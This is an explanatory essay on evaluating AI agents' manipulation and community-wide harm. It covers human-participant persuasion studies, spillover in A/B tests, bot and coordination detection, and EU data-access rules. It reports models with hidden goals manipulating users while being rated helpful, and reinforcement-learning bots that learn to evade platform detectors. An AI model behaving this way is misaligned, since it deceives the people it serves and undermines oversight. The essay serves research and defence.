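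An explicit plan to exploit someone in an agent's reasoning is good evidence of manipulation, but a kind explanation is poor evidence that the agent isn't manipulative. Benchmarks that score the reasoning along with the replies, as CogManip does, may also be unfair to models that reveal their aims. It is more useful to compare the reasoning with the agent's behaviour. If a model gives dangerous advice only to the gullible version of a user and says it did so out of concern for that user's wellbeing, the difference in advice is more informative than the explanation.

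### Tests with human participants

Testing whether an agent's manipulation works requires human participants, because simulated users can only show what the agent tries. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the rest read cards that argued for one side. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, and another had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

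In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% from the second. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version with only a goal strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so results from one country may not hold in another.

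More manipulation therefore didn't reliably lead to more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, though the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons. Participants risked only small bonuses on invented charities, funds and supplements, so we can't tell from the study how much real harm the model could do.

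Google DeepMind also uses such tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, it ran a study with 610 people in Britain. The new model used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective, and its results were not close to the company's alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the threshold. If 20% of people who read cards instead of talking to the model changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those who talked to it did. That is a large effect. The model card doesn't give the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the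 company assesses.

People's opinions of an agent are a poor substitute for testing whether it manipulates them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. The odds of participants choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

Google DeepMind's tests were not designed to find an agent that has learned whom to target. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody uses a model to manipulate others, so it makes sense to give the model a goal and measure its average effect. But a group making up 2% of the population would account for only about eight of the 421 people who talked to the model in the Gemini 3 Pro study. Even if the model influenced all eight, the average would barely change. The larger study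 leaves the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work. Testing it would be ethically difficult, because researchers would have to expose people to manipulation they expected to work.

All of these evaluations also test one person at a time. Participants in Google DeepMind's studies could neither see that others had agreed with the model nor warn them about it.

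## Measuring harm across a community

An agent's effects on people who never encountered it, called spillovers, don't show up in any single conversation. They also distort the A/B tests companies normally run, in which a company gives a change to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest.

Suppose giving an agent to everyone on a platform would raise hostility by 10 points, with five coming from people's own contact with the agent and five from other people's angrier posts. If the platform tests the agent on half the users, hostility among those users rises by 5 points directly and by half of the other five, a total of 7.5. Among the untreated users it rises by 2.5. The difference between the groups is 5 points, which is half the effect of full deployment. Treating more people doesn't fix this, because even with 99% of users treated, hostility would rise by 9.95 points in the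 treated group and 4.95 in the untreated group, and the difference would still be 5.

Spillover can also make an effect look too large. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a delivery app that gets some customers to order faster. Those customers take up the available drivers and the others wait longer, so the change looks better than it is. Similarly, a writing assistant in a community may win replies for its users by taking them from everybody else, and that gain would disappear if everyone had the assistant.

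In the field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a campaign directly altered at most about one in 400 of the videos a user was shown, but total use rose by about 2% in the campaign week, and night-time use by nearly 15%, because the recommender adapted. If treated and untreated users train the same recommender, what it learns from one group can also change what it shows the other, even if the two groups never talk.

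### Randomising whole communities

The usual remedy is to give the agent to some communities and not to others, so that most people who influence each other are in the same experimental group. This is simple for separate forums. On a large platform, researchers have to identify the communities from records of follows, messages and shares between users.

Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, tested a change meant to increase video sharing on Kuaishou, randomising individuals in one test and clusters of connected users in another run at the same time. Sharing rose by 7.8% in the first test and 26.6% in the second, presumably because people who receive videos tend to send some back. Even the larger figure is probably too low, because more than half of the videos went to people who mostly still had the old version. Only 44.7% of shares on Kuaishou stayed within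 a cluster, and the tests covered 2% of users.

At Facebook, Karrer and colleagues used a test on clusters of users to find an effect on creators that tests on individuals had missed. The company had redesigned the reply buttons on Stories, which are short-lived photo and video posts. Over two weeks, viewers in the cluster test sent 11.1% more text replies but 23.8% fewer emoji replies. The number of active creators who got any response fell 1.2%, and the number of people creating stories each day fell 0.25%. The earlier tests did not detect these drops because each creator's audience included both treated and untreated viewers.

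The cost is statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting an effect that exists. People in the same community resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of strangers. The formula for correlated judgements applies here too. If members of a 5,000-person community have a correlation of only 0.01, the community is worth

5,000 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.01) ≈ 98

independent people. A test on 200 such communities involves a million people but has about the power of a test on 19,600. Doubling the size of each community would barely help, so researchers need more communities. But if they divide the platform into smaller ones, more friendships cross the boundaries and more spillover gets through.

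Researchers can recover some statistical power by adjusting for how people behaved before the test. Min and colleagues reduced the variance of one estimate, the effect on users' return rate after 28 days, by about 94% this way. The plausible range for the effect was −0.32% to 0.66% before the adjustment and 0.001% to 0.24% after it. The adjustment works well for outcomes that a company has recorded for years. It would help less with feelings towards political opponents, since few platforms have surveyed their users about those feelings.

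A smaller design treats a person and their contacts together but measures only that person. *Ego Group Partition* (2024) notes that this design has limited statistical power because the contacts don't count towards the result.

### Staggered introductions and long-term holdouts

Platforms often introduce a feature to a growing share of users, which can reveal spillover without a map of who influences whom. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) proposed measuring the average across all users instead of comparing treated users with untreated ones. In the hostility example, giving the agent to 10% of users raises the average by 1 point, half of it through spillover. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of users, full deployment would raise the average by 10 points, which matches the true effect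 in the example.

The difficulty is that any error also grows tenfold. If chance alone could move the average by 0.3 points, the estimate for full deployment could be wrong by 3. A curved relationship is much harder to extrapolate. Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024), in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, describe the relationship with a polynomial of degree β. If the introduction stops at a share p of users, extrapolating to everyone multiplies the variance by

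(β/p)^(2β)

With p = 0.1, this is 100 for a straight line and 160,000 for a curve of degree 2. As a remedy, the researchers choose part of the population and introduce the feature to a larger share of it. This requires less extrapolation but misses effects that cross the boundary between that part and the rest.

Extrapolation would also miss a sudden change in norms, like the one in the experiment on naming faces, if the introduction stopped below the tipping point. An outside event during the introduction, such as an election, could raise hostility by itself. Introducing the agents to different communities on randomly chosen dates helps to separate their effect from that of outside events.

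Measuring slow effects requires a holdout group, which goes without a change for months or years after everyone else has it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Ordinary tests last three days to three months. The experts thought that long-term effects are rarely the opposite of short-term ones. At Netflix, results after two weeks and two months would have led to the same decision in 95% of tests.

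The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking for a random group of users, and removing the rules against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements had the biggest effects. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active, so a one-month test would have been misleading about the long-term effect.

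These results concern activity, and there is no equivalent record for hostility or norms. Holdouts are also usually small, which limits their statistical power, and some members leave before the end. A holdout of scattered individuals has the same spillover problem as any other test, because they still read everyone else's posts. Measuring a slow change in a community would require holding out whole communities for a year or more, and a company that expects to make money from what it is testing has little reason to do that.

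### What to measure

A well-designed experiment can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues describe "tunnel vision", in which a discussion narrows to a few aspects of an issue even though the community hasn't split into camps. A measure of political balance would miss this narrowing, and the other common measures also have gaps.

| Measure | Typical method | What it can miss |
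|---|---|---|
| Attitudes towards opponents | Surveys of warmth towards each side | People who have left |
| Diversity of views | Range of positions or topics in posts | Whether people discuss them or trade insults |
| Concentration of attention | Share of replies that go to the top 10% of posts | Whether the popular posts are any good |
| Unanswered posts | Share of posts with no reply | Whether a reply is friendly, or from a person |
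| Departures | Members who stop visiting | Why they left, and who stays but falls silent |
| Norms | What members think others approve of, and how often they post insults | Gradual changes that also shift the baseline |

An agent can improve one of these while making another worse. For example, a community of 1,000 people might include 800 who rate their opponents at 50 on the warmth scale and 200 who rate them at 10, for an average of 42. The 200 belong to a minority that the agent's provocative posts keep mocking, and 150 of them leave. The average among those who remain rises to almost 48, although nobody feels any warmer and the community has lost most of its minority. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by surveying everyone who was there at the start, including those who left.

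In the Stories test, an agent rewarded for text replies would have favoured the new design, even though fewer creators got a response. An agent rewarded for leaving no post unanswered could reply to every post itself, and people might then reply to each other less, as they did in the Thanksgiving threads with generic AI agents. Stray and colleagues tested rankings that slightly reduced polarisation, but people also reported slightly worse experiences. Researchers should therefore choose several measures before an experiment and report each separately, since a combined score would let a gain in one hide a loss in another.

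### Finding accounts that act together

When a group of accounts causes harm by acting together, investigators can look for the group directly. They first record each account's activity, such as the links it posted, the phrases it used and the times it was active. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains how to turn these records into a network that connects accounts with similar behaviour. Common actions get less weight because two strangers are more likely to share the same famous video than the same obscure web page.

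The investigators then have to check whether the accounts are more similar than people acting independently would be. Suppose 10,000 accounts each post 10 links, chosen independently from 1,000 equally popular ones. Any given pair has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sharing three or more links. But there are about 50 million pairs, so around 4,000 of them will share that many by chance. Five shared links would be much better evidence, since probably no pair would share that many by chance. Real links vary in popularity and real people follow the same news, so investigators also need to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary ones that discuss the same subjects.

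Crude operations are easy to find. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) looked only for wording that Chinese-language accounts repeated in posts X had classified as Japanese. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. This rule identified 734,173 accounts active between May 2024 and March 2026, and their posts were overwhelmingly non-political.

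X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions and may have been looking for the same repetition. The figure also excludes coordinated accounts that never repeated themselves.

Language models weaken this kind of detection because they can express one message in many ways, so accounts with a common purpose need not share any wording. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the effect by adding fictional AI-written campaigns to real data from 195 Telegram channels, so they knew which channels belonged to a campaign. Detectors that relied on identical text, shared links or timing each failed when a campaign didn't leave that trace. A detector that compared the meaning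 of posts found every busy campaign, even across languages, but it largely missed quiet ones. For those, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

Ordinary people also act together. Supporters of a strike may post the same slogan within an hour, and fans may all share a trailer. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes can align people's behaviour without any coordination. A genuine grassroots movement is even harder to distinguish from a campaign, because its members do coordinate. Similar behaviour shows that accounts are connected, but investigators need other evidence to show that they are fake or run by one operator.

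False alarms may also fall more heavily on some groups than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis made their detector sensitive enough to find most of one quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. The rate was 30% among channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 2% among Palestinian and Arab ones. A detector that looked for similar wording had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rate is unreliable, but outlets that relay the same sources can look like a campaign.

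A campaign can also become harder to identify when it succeeds. In a simulated version of Telegram, some independent AI-run channels picked up the campaign's claims, and the detector then flagged a number of them as members of the campaign. None of the detectors worked in this simulation, because its channels all used the same language model and their posts were about 40 times more alike than real posts. If people write more of their posts with AI, detectors may have the same problem on real platforms.

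### How well detection works

Another approach is to judge each account by whether AI wrote its posts. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on messages in which language models imitated particular Reddit and Telegram users. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random AI message as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector scored 0.97 on their own data but only about 0.72 on single posts from real Twitter accounts, where existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Detection may be even less accurate on today's accounts, because researchers had identified the Twitter bots through messages that revealed they were bots.

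Many members use AI to translate or tidy up their writing, so knowing that AI wrote a post doesn't show that anyone is manipulating people. And *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that individual messages can look organic while the influence appears only as a shift in the whole discussion.

The closest test of a learning agent used bots trained by reinforcement learning. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bot accounts. The bots earned reward for gaining human followers and shifting opinions, and lost reward when a detector suspended them. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 actively participated and reported accounts they suspected were bots.

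The researchers scored these reports from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to people who caught most of the bots and made few false accusations. Participants aged 35 or over scored 0.57 and younger ones 0.34. These subgroups were small, and 84% of the recruits were men, so the age difference may not hold elsewhere. Combining people's reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than either alone. Detection can also get harder over time, because an agent that loses reward when a platform suspends it has an incentive to learn what the platform overlooks.

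Platforms have information that outsiders lack, such as login records, but the public mostly has to take their findings on trust. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X said it had found 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts, about 200 of which allegedly mainly posted against AI data centres. Those 200 are 0.1% of the total, which fits Ichikawa and colleagues' finding that most such accounts are not political. The number of accounts does not show how many people they reached or persuaded. X also belongs to the same corporate group as xAI, which builds AI data centres, so independent confirmation would be especially valuable.

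### Who can look

Independent researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the data available to produce it.

The strongest legal remedy is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to give researchers data for studying systemic risks. It covers only services with more than 45 million users in the EU, so smaller forums are excluded. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the covered services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Reddit's inclusion is particularly useful because its forums are separate communities that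 researchers can compare.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of conference notes, calls Article 40 of the Act helpful but imperfect. One weakness is that the Act never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such data might show that a forum is becoming more hostile, but it would be almost useless for detecting coordination, because hourly post totals, for example, don't show which accounts keep posting together.

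Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their design and algorithms, including harm to civic discourse, elections and mental well-being. Platforms must also pay for independent audits, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These duties are better suited to addressing a slow rise in hostility than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because a regulator can assess the effect on public debate without first identifying a person whose decision the system distorted.

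In practice, enforcement has concentrated on other matters. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that fines under the Act total €870 million, 86% of it from the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. CCDH's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) reports that regulators are now testing platforms' risk assessments, with a focus on child safety and addictive design. On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on how well the Act is working.

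### Continuous monitoring and its risks

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to go further and scan live traffic continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits of the results. Companies would have to disclose promptly when they flag an account and have a way to deal with mistakes. An "AI Influence Observatory" of academic groups, charities and international bodies would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Users could also choose to have suspicious posts labelled or hidden.

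The proposal sensibly has monitors look at whether accounts are authentic and independent, so nobody would have to decide which political claims are true. An observatory could also check disclosures like X's, something neither the platform nor a government can do impartially when its own interests are involved. But the scientists acknowledge that organised human movements can resemble AI swarms, and that governments could use badly designed rules against platforms or speech they dislike.

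As in a random audit, false alarms could outnumber correct ones even with an accurate detector. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts belong to coordinated campaigns, and a detector flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 8,000 coordinated accounts and 99,900 ordinary ones, so about 7% of the flagged accounts would be coordinated. Publishing the flags promptly would then do more harm than good. It would be better to have a person investigate each flag, tell the account holder, and publish individual cases only after a review.

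Even an accurate detector can compromise privacy. To find linked accounts, a platform has to analyse who was active when and with whom, which could also reveal that a dissident runs two anonymous accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms which identify systemic risks will probably also have to assess the effects on data protection. They also recommend collecting as little personal data as possible, which conflicts with constantly scanning all activity. A reasonable limit would be to delete the records of unflagged accounts quickly and give outsiders only totals unless they are investigating a particular case.

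Public audits are the strongest part of the proposal, provided they measure errors as well as successes. Auditors could plant harmless fictional campaigns, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, and publish how often a detector finds them and how often it wrongly flags each political group. Schroeder and colleagues also propose testing detectors in simulated networks, but every detector failed in the simulated Telegram, which suggests that such results could be badly misleading.

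Monitoring for coordinated accounts would miss a single feed-ranking agent that makes a community more hostile, because the agent doesn't act through a network of accounts. The best evidence about that harm would come from experiments on whole communities, which usually only the platform can run at scale. An audit that required platforms to run these experiments and publish the results would therefore reveal more about learning agents than an audit limited to fake accounts.
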